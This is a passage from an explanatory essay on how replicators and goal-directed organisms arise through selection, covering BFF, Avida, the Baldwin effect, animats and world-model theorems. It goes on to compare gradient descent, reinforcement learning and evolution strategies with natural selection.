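| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

(The value 64 helps because it can place the two pointers at the same position in the two programs. Knierim and colleagues call this last method about 25 times more efficient than running BFF, but their counts of programs give a factor of about 53.)

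Replicators therefore arise about six times faster through interaction than through uniform random draws. Interaction seems to help largely by making useful bytes more common, since random strings with the same mix of bytes produce replicators even faster. In this experiment, the first replicator is a result of about 25 bits with uniform random draws, but only 16 or 17 bits with the best mix of bytes. John Koza had also found self-replicating Lisp programs by random search in earlier work, according to *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025).

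A replicator still has to interact with other programs to spread and take over. When Knierim and colleagues also stopped the programs from building up long chains of copied and recombined pieces, replicators still appeared but no longer took over.

The experiments show that selection can start without anyone defining a goal or a score, but they give little indication of how likely this is in chemistry. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) points out that the programs in *Computational Life* depend on a fixed interpreter, the software that reads each byte and carries out the instruction. The researchers supplied the interpreter, and one of its instructions copies a byte. On the early Earth, the ability to copy had to come from the molecules' own chemistry.

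### Selection for persistence

Wong and colleagues, who count the survival of stars and minerals as selection, would say that selection began long before anything made copies. They ask the reader to imagine a universe in which nothing slows the approach to equilibrium, so everything turns smoothly into a uniform soup. In the actual universe, atomic nuclei repel each other, many chemical reactions need added energy to start, and rock conducts heat poorly. Structures and stores of unused energy can therefore last a long time.

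Wong and colleagues call the survival of stable structures first-order selection. They call it second-order selection when systems such as stars, convection cells and organisms last by keeping up a process that uses energy. They also propose a third-order selection that favours systems able to keep producing new functions. From this they derive a "law of increasing functional information", which holds that a system's functional information will increase if many of its configurations undergo selection for one or more functions.

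The law has drawn much criticism. Root-Bernstein (2024), in *Evolution is not driven by and toward increasing information and complexity*, rejects the direction it gives to evolution. Wong, Bartlett and colleagues (2024), in *Reply to Root-Bernstein*, answer that increasing complexity is compatible with simple things remaining everywhere. The geneticist Michael Lynch has also attacked the idea that natural selection inevitably makes organisms more complex. A post on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, *Michael Lynch takes apart two attempts to forge new evolutionary "laws"* (2025), supports his view and gives parasites as an immediate counterexample, since many have lost organs that their ancestors had. The reply to Root-Bernstein would also apply to parasites, because one lineage can become simpler while the whole system becomes more varied.

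A more serious problem is that the law presupposes selection for a function, so it can't explain how such selection begins. If the function is persistence, the law is close to a truism, because the structures still around are the ones that lasted. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases*, which adopts the framework, warns that the word "function" may mislead.

Persistence can improve the odds of a first replicator appearing. Long-lived molecules accumulate, and unspent energy remains available to drive reactions. The BFF results suggest that the effect could be large, since a better mix of bytes reduced the number of draws from 29 million to 94,000.

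### Hamidi and Deacon on the limits of evolution

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025, revised 2026), Hamidi and Deacon reach the regress by asking where reward comes from. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns to act in ways that earn more reward, which an engineer defines. In an animal, one theory is that reward depends on how far the body is from its set points, such as the right temperature or acidity. Evolution produced the set points, but evolution needs organisms that already maintain and copy themselves. Hamidi and Deacon therefore conclude that evolution does not explain agency, and that the explanation has to end in the thermodynamics of things that keep themselves going.

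They argue that evolutionary theory presupposes the "self" whose survival it explains, though they don't object to the theory as such. They use "minimal agent" to mean a unit that persists by its own activity and can replicate.

Hamidi and Deacon object to looking for this unit among dissipative structures, such as Bénard cells, because these structures use up the conditions they depend on. A candle flame, for example, burns its wax without replacing it. Physicists have worked out how driven systems absorb and release energy, and their work includes England's bound on self-replication. Hamidi and Deacon say this work doesn't explain how a system comes to direct its activity towards preserving itself.

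A bacterium also uses up its food, but it uses part of the energy to rebuild the membrane and enzymes that let it continue.

Deacon's proposed solution is autogenesis, which links two processes that would each stop if they ran alone. In one, catalysts speed up each other's formation until they run out of ingredients. In the other, loose molecules assemble into a closed container until none are left. If the catalysis also produces the molecules that form the container, containers will form fastest where the catalysis is fastest, so they tend to enclose the catalysts. Being enclosed stops the reaction before it uses up all the ingredients around it. If the container breaks, the catalysts can meet fresh ingredients and make more catalysts and more container. If the pieces close up as two containers with catalysts inside instead of one, the system has reproduced.

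Hamidi and Deacon think heredity could grow out of this. The relation between the two processes survives each cycle of damage and repair, and template molecules might later take over preserving it. They argue that the interpreter has to exist before the template, the reverse of the usual order, because a template carries no usable information unless something can read it. In *Computational Life*, for example, BFF programs would be inert strings without their interpreter. An RNA template depends less on an interpreter, however, because its sequence directly affects how it folds and what it pairs with.

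They also call a ready-made template a near-miracle, and quote Francis Crick, who wrote in 1981 that the origin of life "appears at the moment to be almost a miracle". They object that chance explains any outcome equally well, and that a one-off event can't be repeated or tested. This is true of appeals to luck that give no probability, but when researchers can estimate one, a chance hypothesis makes predictions. Uniform random draws should produce a BFF replicator about once in 29 million tries, which anyone with a computer can check. The estimate for QT45 is much less certain, but further searches of random RNA could test it in the same way.

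Hamidi and Deacon would like to apply autogenesis to the brain, where some researchers think patterns of neural activity copy themselves and compete, but they acknowledge that they have not shown how an autogenic process would start evolution there. They also say that minimal agency is not enough to explain human agency, and that their account doesn't cover the origin of multicellular animals or of nervous systems. They claim only that it is a necessary first step.

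Their paper also doesn't estimate how likely two suitable chemical processes are to occur together, so it is hard to say whether autogenesis needs less luck than a template. The claim that evolution does not explain agency may suggest more than the regress shows. Evolution can't explain the first self-maintaining replicator, but it can still explain why the replicator's descendants have the set points they do.

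### Adaptation without selection

In *Natural induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) claim that some physical systems adapt without natural selection. They consider a network of parts joined by viscoelastic connections, which are like springs that slowly give way under stress. The springs pull in conflicting directions, so no arrangement of the parts can relax all of them. When shaken, the network settles into an arrangement that no small movement would improve. By itself, this ordinary physical relaxation finds only a nearby solution, which may be poor.

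While the network rests in one arrangement, the strained springs stretch a little, which makes that arrangement easier to reach after the next shake. Over many shakes, the springs come to reflect what the resting arrangements had in common. The network can then combine features of several solutions, and begins to settle into arrangements with exceptionally low energy. Nothing has rewarded the network, and because there is only one, there have been no variants to select between.

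Since natural selection isn't needed to build the network either, *Natural Induction* presents the effect as a way out of the regress. If the result holds up, it disproves the common claim that only natural selection can produce adaptation without design. Later authors have begun to use the idea. *De-anthropomorphizing the mind*, for example, makes it part of a general theory of cognition, but using the idea does not provide independent evidence for it.

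The network gets better only at relaxing its own internal tensions. This would help it find energy or repair itself only if the tensions happened to correspond to those problems. Its gains are stored in one set of springs, so they disappear when the network falls apart. Copying would allow them to spread and accumulate over generations. Natural induction might therefore have provided better raw material for the first replicators, but those replicators would still have had to appear.

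### How much luck remains

Some luck at the start seems unavoidable, but the amount is very uncertain. It could be modest if autocatalytic sets or autogenesis can lead to heredity, since those need a suitable mixture rather than one rare sequence. If life began with a ribozyme like QT45, the catalyst alone required about 53 bits of luck, and the complete replicator required more. We can't determine the amount from the fact that life exists on Earth, because of the observation selection effect described earlier.

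However large it was, this luck was needed only once. If the first replicator is a result of $k_0$ bits, its cost can be added to the previous section's formula for building $k$ bits in $m$ steps, which gives a total of about

$$2^{k_0} + m \times 2^{k/m}$$

For a 53-bit replicator and a 1,000-bit structure built in a hundred steps, the first term is about $9 \times 10^{15}$ and the second about 100,000, so nearly all the draws go into getting the replicator. The second term is the same whether the replicator was very unlikely to arise, almost certain to arise, or designed by a programmer. A programmer wrote Avida's ancestor, so its origin involved no luck, and its descendants still evolved EQU when selection rewarded the simpler operations.

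The first replicator to arise by chance may not last. In the Forth experiment, programs that copied whole strings soon replaced the one-byte replicator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also ran random programs for the Z80, a real microprocessor. The early replicators there copied themselves by a roundabout method, and others that used the processor's built-in instructions for copying blocks of memory usually replaced them eventually.

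Some accidents of the starting point survive. In Avida, 8 of the 35 instructions needed for EQU came from the ancestor. If that ancestor had arisen by luck, those 8 would have been partly due to luck, but mutation and selection would still have had to supply the other 27. A lucky origin of life therefore doesn't support the accidental-cluster view, which needs luck long after selection or training has begun.

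## When selection produces organisms with goals of their own

Once copying has begun, selection can build mechanisms as intricate as the programs that perform EQU, but those programs have no goals. They carry out their instructions in order, without representing what the result should be. Trees don't represent a result either, but some animals seem to. A rat that knows where food is will often take a new route when something blocks the old one, which suggests that it represents the food's location and looks for ways to get there. Selection favours the machinery for this only where it helps an animal leave more offspring.

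### When a reflex is enough

A reflex needs little nervous tissue and works the first time. Learning takes time and involves mistakes, and a brain that models its surroundings and compares plans also needs a lot of energy. The human brain, for example, uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest. If one response is always right, an animal born with it will do better than one that has to learn it.

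Imagine an animal that eats berries of two colours, one nourishing and one poisonous, and suppose that the colours occasionally swap roles. An animal that eats the right colour leaves 2 offspring on average, and one that eats the wrong colour leaves half an offspring. A learner always discovers the right colour, but the time and the bad berries cost it 10 percent of its offspring, so it leaves 1.8. If the colours never swap, animals with the right reflex outgrow the learners. If they do swap, a lineage whose fixed reflex is right in a fraction $q$ of generations grows by an average factor of

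$$2^q \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1-q} = 2^{2q-1}$$

per generation. This is more than 1.8 only if $q$ is above about 0.92, so the learners win if the reflex is wrong in more than about one generation in 13.

Mutation can also supply the opposite reflex. After a swap, animals with the newly correct reflex leave four times as many offspring as the others, so even if they start as one in a million, they are as common as the others in about ten generations. If the colours swap every 1,000 generations, selection has time to replace one reflex with the other, and the ability to learn is usually a net disadvantage. If they swap every five generations, a reflex is usually out of date before it has spread.

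An animal can learn by trial and error only if it survives its errors. A rabbit can't learn to avoid foxes by being caught. An animal with a model of its surroundings can reject a bad option without trying it. Such a model is worth the resources it uses if mistakes do serious harm and the surroundings are regular enough to predict. Neither learning nor modelling will help if nothing an animal finds out today is still true tomorrow.

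Dennett arranges these possibilities as a sequence of imaginary creatures. Darwinian creatures are born with fixed responses, and selection removes those that respond badly. Skinnerian creatures, which he names after the psychologist B. F. Skinner, try various actions and repeat the ones that bring a reward. Popperian creatures first test actions in an inner model of the world, so that, in an idea Dennett takes from the philosopher Karl Popper, their hypotheses can die instead of them. (He adds Gregorian creatures, which also use mental tools such as words that they get from others.)

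Popperian creatures are inner optimisers, because they represent outcomes and search for ways to reach them. Skinnerian creatures need only a built-in standard for what counts as a reward. The sequence classifies creatures rather than tracing an actual lineage, but it suggests how selection could assemble a planner in stages, if each stage is useful in itself.

### How learning can guide selection

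Learning can help selection even where the environment never changes. In *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, Hinton and Nowlan (1987) simulated organisms with a neural network of 20 possible connections. Only one of the $2^{20}$ (about a million) possible networks was useful, and a network with 19 correct connections was no better than one with none, so selection alone could not favour networks that were partly right.

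Each organism had 20 genes, one for each connection. A gene could make its connection present, make it absent, or leave it as a switch for the organism to set during its life. The organism learned by trying random combinations of switch settings. If it found the good network, it stopped and kept those settings. Its offspring inherited its genes but not these settings.

The search never succeeded without learning, but with learning it succeeded after far fewer than a million organisms. If an organism has time for 1,000 trials and all its fixed genes are correct, it finds the good network about 3 percent of the time with 15 switches, which have 32,768 combinations. The figure rises to 62 percent with ten switches and almost 100 percent with five. Organisms with more correct genes are therefore fitter, so selection can accumulate correct genes one at a time. Houghton (2024), in *Cooperation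 as well as learning*, describes learning as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

Learning doesn't reduce the number of trials needed to find the good network for the first time. If half of all genes start as switches, a quarter start correct and a quarter start wrong, then each connection is right half the time on any one trial, and the average chance of success per trial is 1 in $2^{20}$, the same as with entirely random genes. But a trial takes far fewer resources than producing an organism, and Hinton and Nowlan argue that a trial can help the search almost as much.

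Learning also helps to preserve the solution. When an organism with 20 correct genes mates with an ordinary one, the offspring get a mixture of genes and most lose the good network. In the simulation, a good genotype had on average fewer than one good offspring without learning and more than one with it, so it could spread only with learning.

The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed an effect of this kind in 1896. The effect can eventually make learning unnecessary, since an organism born with the right connections doesn't have to spend time finding them. But in the simulation, selection for replacing the last few switches with inborn connections was very weak, because organisms could almost always set those switches in a few trials.

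Hinton and Nowlan call their example extreme and unrealistic, and say that the Baldwin effect is of little interest to biologists who believe selection already has smooth paths to follow. But the example does establish that a mechanism with no useful intermediate forms can evolve if the organisms search during their lives.

However, the organisms must be able to recognise the good network when they find it, or they would go on changing their switches. Hinton and Nowlan note in a footnote that this ability has to exist before the Baldwin effect can begin. They conclude that some features which genes now specify may once have been "behavioral goals" of the organism's ancestors. The simulation gives its organisms the ability to recognise success, so it can't explain how a standard of success evolves.

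### Inheriting a standard of good and bad

Ackley and Littman (1991) let evolution supply the standard as well. Their agents lived in a simulated world with food and predators, and each agent's genes set the initial weights of two neural networks. The action network determined what the agent did. The evaluation network scored how good the agent's situation was, based on what it sensed. When the score rose, a learning rule made the agent more likely to repeat what it had just done, and when it fell, less likely. Learning changed the action network during the agent's life but not the evaluation network, which Ackley and Littman describe as specifying inherited goals.

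These agents would learn to approach food if their evaluation networks gave a high number near it, even though no one had told them that food was good. They would then probably leave more offspring. An agent whose network gave a high number near predators would learn to approach them and would probably leave none. Selection therefore acted on the agents' goals through the behaviour they learned from those goals.

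*Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) notes that engineers usually define the reward in reinforcement learning. Nobody defines it for an animal, whose senses supply a great deal of information that indicates only very indirectly how well the animal is doing or how it should change. The survey *Learning and evolution* suggests that evolution may be able to turn this information into reinforcement signals that the animal generates for itself.

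In Ackley and Littman's design, a stored objective can be useful without a model of the world or a search through plans, because it can direct trial-and-error learning. This challenges the accidental-cluster view's assumption that a stored objective is useless without a planner. If a crude model appears later, it can use the existing objective, so selection can favour the parts separately. The argument shows that the parts could evolve in this order, but it doesn't establish that they did so in the brains of real animals.

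### Evolving the pursuit of fitness

Selection might be able to act on an even simpler inner standard. *Active causation and the origin of meaning* (van Hateren, 2013) presents a model in which organisms estimate their own fitness and behave more randomly when the estimate is low.

The model gives each organism a heritable type $h$, which is just a number, and gives the environment a number $E$ that drifts unpredictably, both slowly and quickly. The expected number of offspring is

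$$f = 3\,e^{-(h-E)^2/50}\;e^{-N/K}$$

where $N$ is the size of the population and $K$, which is 10,000, reflects how many organisms the environment can support. In a nearly empty world, an organism that matches its environment exactly leaves 3 offspring. One that is 5 units off leaves 1.8, and one that is 10 units off leaves 0.4, so its line soon dies out.

In the basic version of the model, mutations have the same typical size in every organism. If they are too small, the population can't keep up when $E$ changes quickly, and if they are too large, well-adapted types quickly mutate into worse ones. In the extended version, mutations are small when the organism's estimate of its own fitness is high and large when it is low. The mutations still have no preferred direction, but a lineage tends to stay where it is doing well and scatter where it is doing badly. Real cells also mutate more under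 stress, such as when they are short of nutrients. Van Hateren ran 100 competitions between the two versions, using various mutation sizes for the basic one, and the extended version gradually drove the basic one towards extinction.

Van Hateren then applied the same rule to behaviour. An organism lived for about 100 time steps, but each behaviour lasted only about 4, so the organism could respond to changes that were much too fast for its lineage to follow. In a further version, it estimated the results of several possible behaviours before choosing one. In each version, the organisms that adjusted their randomness did better than those that didn't. These versions correspond roughly to Dennett's sequence, though van Hateren's organisms change their behaviour at random instead of repeating what brought a reward, as Skinner's animals do.

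*E. coli* finds food in a similar way. It swims in a straight line and then turns in a random direction, but it turns less often while the concentration of food is rising, so it ends up near the food.

Van Hateren calls high fitness a "genuine goal" of organisms that use an estimate of their own fitness, and expects it to consist in practice of many sub-goals, such as finding food and avoiding danger. Whether "genuine" is the right word is a philosophical question, discussed later. The organisms in his model use their exact fitness. He reports similar results for somewhat inaccurate estimates, but assumes that a reasonable estimate has already evolved. The model therefore demonstrates that selection favours using a good estimate once organisms have one, but doesn't explain how they get it.

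### Purposeful behaviour without inner goals

Selection can also produce behaviour that looks purposeful in agents that probably have no goals. For example, in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute simulated worlds of up to 1,024 by 1,024 squares, with populations of over 60,000 agents. Each agent had a small neural network with 10,000 to 25,000 weights. To survive, it had to collect water, energy and a material called biomass, and with enough of these it could produce a copy of itself with slightly altered weights.

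The agents received no reward, and their weights never changed during their lives. Aaron Walsman, who led the study, says in John's article *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (2026) that "the only way an agent changes is through mutation."

One of the worlds was a beach, with sea on one side and land on the other. In a typical run, agents without a sense of direction wandered onto the land, failed to find their way back, and died of thirst. Their bodies left biomass on the beach where no survivor could reach it, which gradually starved the population in the water. The last agent died after about 185,000 time steps. Agents with a simple compass began the same way, but after about 150,000 steps some were travelling inland, collecting biomass and returning to the sea. By 200,000 steps they had cleared the beach, and the population lasted until the run ended at 2 million steps.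 Such trips evolved in every run with compass-carrying agents on maps of 256 by 256 squares or larger.

These agents' networks have no memory, so they can't carry a plan from one step to the next, although to an observer they seem to make a journey for food and then set off home for water. An agent can sense which way it is facing and how much water and food it is carrying, and that may be enough to explain the return journey. With a rule such as "if short of water, go west", an agent would return without needing to represent the sea.

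Results from other maps fit this explanation. On an island or a narrow strip of land, walking straight east or west always leads to water, and all four populations with a compass survived on each map. Around a lake, no single direction always leads to water, and two of the four populations died out. Bejjani and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference in survival, although four runs per map is a small sample. An agent that could search for a route to water should cope with any of these shapes.

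Much smaller artificial brains raise the same doubt, and researchers can inspect every part of them. *A Tale of Two Animats* (Albantakis, 2017) discusses simulated creatures called animats, which score by catching falling blocks of size 1 and avoiding those of size 3. Each animat has at most two sensors, two motors and four hidden elements between them, all simple switches. The task isn't quite trivial, because an animat with two sensors has to combine what it senses at different moments to work out a block's size and direction.

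Fifty populations started without any connections between these elements and evolved for 60,000 generations. Thirteen of them produced animats that never made a mistake. Anyone watching such an animat would say it was trying to catch small blocks, and would predict its behaviour perfectly.

Albantakis asks whether this description is true of the animat or only useful to the observer. One way to find out is to measure how much information the animat's inner state carries about its surroundings beyond what its sensors register at that moment. A camera scores zero, however many pixels it has. On average the measure rises as animats evolve, so better animats do represent more. But even larger animats with ten hidden elements reached only about 0.6 bits in a similar task. And even if an experimenter can read information from a brain, the brain may not use it.

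Albantakis prefers to examine how the parts of the brain affect each other. In 6 of the 13 perfect populations, the brains had connections that ran in loops, while in the others signals passed only forwards from the sensors to the motors. Integrated information theory, a contested theory of consciousness, implies that only brains with loops can be unified systems with boundaries of their own. Albantakis concludes that a forward-only brain, though just as fit, is a cascade of switches that can't have goals. She claims that the looped brains meet one condition for having goals, but not that they have them.

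The behaviour can't settle the question, whether or not one accepts the theory. Nothing suggests that either kind of brain compares possible actions by their outcomes, so neither appears to be an inner optimiser. Internal structure may start to matter in harder worlds. When the animats had to catch blocks of sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, a task that required more memory, they evolved more integrated brains. Albantakis explains that a forward-only network could in principle perform any task, but would often need more elements and connections than a network with loops.

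### What a capable agent must contain

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have an internal model of the world. A collection of reflexes without such a model therefore couldn't perform every task, however large it was. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued for something close to the opposite view in 1991, saying that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal one.

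Their theorem concerns an agent that receives a goal as an instruction and then acts. A goal can be a sequence of sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then push it, then reach the window", and the number of sub-goals is its depth. A goal can also allow several alternative sequences, and the agent succeeds if it completes any one of them. The theorem requires only that, for every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent.

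The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose we want to know how often a sticky door opens when a robot pushes it. We let the robot press one of two buttons and then push the door 100 times. If it presses blue, it succeeds if the door opens at most $k$ times. If it presses red, it succeeds if the door opens more than $k$ times. A competent robot will choose whichever outcome is more likely. If the door opens on 70 percent of pushes, the robot will press red when $k$ is well below 70 and blue when $k$ is well above it. We can therefore estimate the probability by varying $k$ and finding where the robot switches buttons, without looking inside the robot or watching the door.

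Let $P$ be the true probability that an action in one state leads to some other state, and $\hat P$ the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues prove that

$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the door, with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and at most 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. For an event with a probability of 1 percent, the limit on the error at depth 101 is about 1.5 percentage points, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be very capable without having learned about rare events.

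The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the transition probabilities never change. It also assumes that the agent observes the state completely and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions, though $\delta$ must be below one half for agents that act at random. It also proves that a narrower range of goals is enough.

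Richens and colleagues tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The method still recovered fairly accurate models, and the average error fell as the agents became able to handle deeper goals.

Agents whose goals end with their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be perfect at all such goals while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. A creature that only has to respond correctly to each situation doesn't need a model in this sense, which fits the comparison of the resources that reflexes and planning require.

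"World model" has several meanings, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even an agent's rule for choosing actions can count as containing one. In the theorem, it means that the agent's choices contain enough information for someone to reconstruct how the environment behaves. Richens and colleagues say that this doesn't prove that the agent uses the model to plan. They also criticise the good regulator theorem of 1970, which supposedly proved that anything that controls a system must contain a model of it. The "model" in that theorem can be a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation. Van Hateren relies on the 1970 theorem when he argues that organisms which regulate themselves well must model their environment, so that part of his case is weaker than it looks.

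The new theorem doesn't explain how a model arises. It would apply equally to an animal, a trained network, a machine that someone designed and a system that formed by chance. It also takes the agent's goals as given, so it can't be used to determine whether an agent has a goal of its own.

It does, however, undermine one way of calculating the odds against a capable agent. An agent that is competent at enough long tasks already has a world model, so a process that selects for that competence also selects for the model. The model doesn't have to arise by separate luck, as the accidental-cluster view assumes. Richens and colleagues think this may have happened in nature, where an animal often has to succeed at its first attempt because failure would kill it. They offer this as a possible explanation, not a finding about any species.

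### Why organisms don't pursue fitness

Selection retains traits that increase fitness, but hardly any organism tries to increase its fitness. Animals pursue food, warmth and mates. Even humans, who can understand the idea of fitness, rarely treat it as a reason to act.

Fitness would be an impractical goal. An animal can taste sugar within a second of biting into a fruit, but it can't sense how many surviving grandchildren the fruit will bring it, and by the time it has any, it is too late to learn from them. Van Hateren points out that to know its fitness exactly, an organism would need an accurate simulation of itself, its environment and the other organisms evolving around it. It can, however, have rules of thumb based on things it can sense that were associated with reproduction in its ancestors. The set points for temperature and acidity that Hamidi and Deacon discuss are goals of this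 sort.

Selection also has little power to correct a rule of thumb that is nearly right. Suppose a more accurate goal affects only one life in 10,000, and increases the number of offspring in that life by 10 percent. Its average advantage is one part in 100,000, which is too small to overcome genetic drift in a population of 10,000, even if the more accurate goal has no drawbacks. If it requires a slightly larger brain, selection will probably favour the cruder goal.

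The difference between an organism's goals and the reasons selection favoured them becomes obvious when the environment changes. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon. At night this used to be the sea, but street lamps now draw many of them inland. A taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit, and now leads people to drinks that contain no nourishment. Selection made sex a goal for people because it led to reproduction, but contraception lets them have sex without reproducing.

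Learning and planning can widen the gap between what an organism does and what would help it reproduce. A turtle with an outdated reflex goes the wrong way, whereas people who like sweetness have invented sugar-free sweeteners. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) raise the possibility of simulated agents that learn from rewards unlearning reproduction. This could happen if, for example, the reward depended on an agent's energy and mating used energy up. Selection would then act against those agents, but only over generations, while an agent can learn within its lifetime to avoid mating.

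These goals are unintended, but chance assembly doesn't explain them. Someone who knew that our ancestors' sweetest food was ripe fruit could have predicted that we would like sugar. Chance can still decide between cues that work equally well. If the sea had always been both the brightest and the loudest direction, hatchlings that followed light and hatchlings that followed sound would have been equally fit, so selection couldn't have favoured either. Selection also couldn't favour the forward-only animats over those with loops, because both caught every small block and avoided every large one.

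## How far the training of AI systems resembles blind selection

Companies usually make an AI system by training a single neural network, rather than by letting many versions compete and copying the survivors. The training has two stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large collection of text. During post-training, engineers train it further on particular tasks, often by reinforcement learning. In both stages, a program repeatedly makes small changes to the network's weights, each starting from the result of the last. Training can therefore build on partial successes, as natural selection does, but it differs in where the changes come from and who decides what counts as success.

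The table compares several processes that can produce an improbable result. One of them, evolution strategies, trains a network by scoring many randomly altered copies of it and shifting its weights towards those of the better copies.

| Process | Source of variation | Do steps follow a slope? | Who sets the criterion? | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Independent random draws | No | Whoever checks the draws | Nothing |
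| Natural selection | Undirected mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Only on average, through differences in reproduction | Nobody | The genes of those that reproduce |
| Animal breeding | The same as in natural selection | Only on average, through the breeder's choices | The breeder | The genes of the chosen animals |
| Evolution strategies | Random changes to copies of a network | Roughly, using an estimate from the copies' scores | Engineers | One blended set of weights |
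| Reinforcement learning | Random choices among possible actions | Yes, using an estimate from the actions tried | Engineers, or people who rate the results | The adjusted weights |
| Pretraining | Random starting weights and random batches of text | Yes, using a calculation for each batch | Engineers choose the score, and the text supplies the answers | The adjusted weights |

### Following the slope

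Pretraining uses gradient descent, the method that found the square root of two in Flint's example. A loss function $L$ measures how bad the network's predictions are. For each weight, the program calculates how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased a little. It then changes all the weights at once:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of weights after $t$ steps, $\nabla L$ is the list of slopes, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. If a weight has a slope of 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the step lowers that weight by 0.02.

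Mutation has no information about which direction lowers the loss. On a smooth slope, a small random change to a million weights makes the loss worse half the time. It typically moves the network only about a thousandth as far in the best direction as a gradient step of the same length.

Gradient descent produces directed variation by the definition that Kronfeldner takes from Sober, since each change happens because it should improve the score. The program also makes only one change at a time and keeps it without comparing it with any other, so strictly speaking it does not select between variants. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that it accumulates small improvements, which is also how selection produces things that are unlikely to assemble by chance.

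Gradient descent and blind selection share a weakness. A slope reflects only the effect of very small changes, so it doesn't guide training towards a group of weights that would be useful once complete but does nothing yet. A network in this situation resembles the Avida populations that were rewarded only for EQU. Both processes also favour immediate improvement, so gradient descent will take a step that lowers the loss now even if it makes a later improvement harder to reach.

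### When learning follows the replicator equation

Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the system tries different actions and those that earn more reward become more common. In one simple case the resemblance is exact. Suppose an agent has two actions, which earn average rewards of $r_1$ and $r_2$. It stores a number for each action, $y_1$ and $y_2$, and chooses the first action with probability

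$$p_1 = \frac{e^{y_1}}{e^{y_1} + e^{y_2}}$$

and the second with probability $p_2 = 1 - p_1$. This rule is a softmax policy, and language models use the same formula to turn numbers into probabilities for the next word. The agent's average reward is $\bar r = p_1 r_1 + p_2 r_2$. If learning follows the slope of $\bar r$ uphill, each stored number changes at the rate

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

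The natural gradient is a version of this method that measures the length of a step by how much the probabilities change, instead of by how much the stored numbers change. For a softmax policy it removes the factor $p_i$, so that

$$\frac{dy_i}{dt} = r_i - \bar r$$

It follows from the softmax formula that $p_1$ changes at the rate $p_1 p_2$ times the difference between $dy_1/dt$ and $dy_2/dt$. With the natural gradient this difference is $r_1 - r_2$. Since $p_2(r_1 - r_2)$ equals $r_1 - \bar r$,

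$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = p_1\,(r_1 - \bar r)$$

This is the replicator equation, with reward in place of fitness and the probability of an action in place of a variant's share of the population. *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the general idea the "population-policy equivalence" and credits it to earlier work by Bloembergen and colleagues.

The ordinary gradient only resembles the replicator equation, and the extra factor $p_i$ slows learning greatly when a good action is rare. For example, an action that starts with a probability of one in a million and earns 0.01 more reward than its rival becomes as likely as the rival after about 1,380 units of time under the replicator equation. That is almost the same as the 1,390 generations calculated earlier for a gene with a 1 percent advantage. The ordinary gradient with the same learning rate takes about 50 million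 units of time.

*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) gives an example of how learners respond when their surroundings change. The learner wins by matching an opponent's coin, and the opponent shows heads for the first 40 percent of the rounds and tails for the rest. The learner soon settles on heads. When the opponent switches, a learner trained by an ordinary policy gradient is slow to return to tails because it has become so unlikely to choose it. Adding a third action that always loses makes the delay much longer. A learner that follows a discrete form of the replicator equation adapts quickly in both cases.

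The correspondence has limits. The "population" consists of the possible actions of one agent, so no agents reproduce or die. The derivation also gives each action a separate parameter, whereas a neural network uses the same weights in many situations, so a reward for one answer can change its answers to unrelated questions. Like the replicator equation, the learning rule only changes how common existing variants are. A softmax policy gives every action a nonzero probability, but an action so rare that the agent never tries it can't earn a reward.

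### Selecting among altered copies

Evolution strategies look much more like selection, since they do involve a population of networks. The version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied to language models starts each round by making $N$ copies of the model and adding a different list of small random numbers, $\varepsilon_n$, to the weights of each copy. It scores every copy on the task and then updates the original model:

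$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

$Z_n$ is the number of standard deviations by which copy $n$ scored above the average, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate. Copies that scored below the average have a negative $Z_n$, so the update moves the model away from them. The program then discards all the copies and makes new ones from the updated model, whereas the survivors in a natural population remain different from one another.

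If a change to a weight tends to occur in the better copies, the sum moves the weight in that direction. The update therefore estimates the slope without calculating it. The method also has a formal connection with selection. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, proves that if a population's traits always follow a bell-shaped distribution, the replicator equation is the natural gradient of average fitness. Qiu and colleagues use a simplified form of an algorithm based on that gradient.

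An estimate made this way is very noisy. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (2026), an analysis of a related method, gives the variance from one random direction as proportional to $mn + 1$ for a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, this factor is about a million, so one might expect to need about a million copies to distinguish the slope from the noise. Many researchers assumed for reasons like this that evolution strategies could not work on large models.

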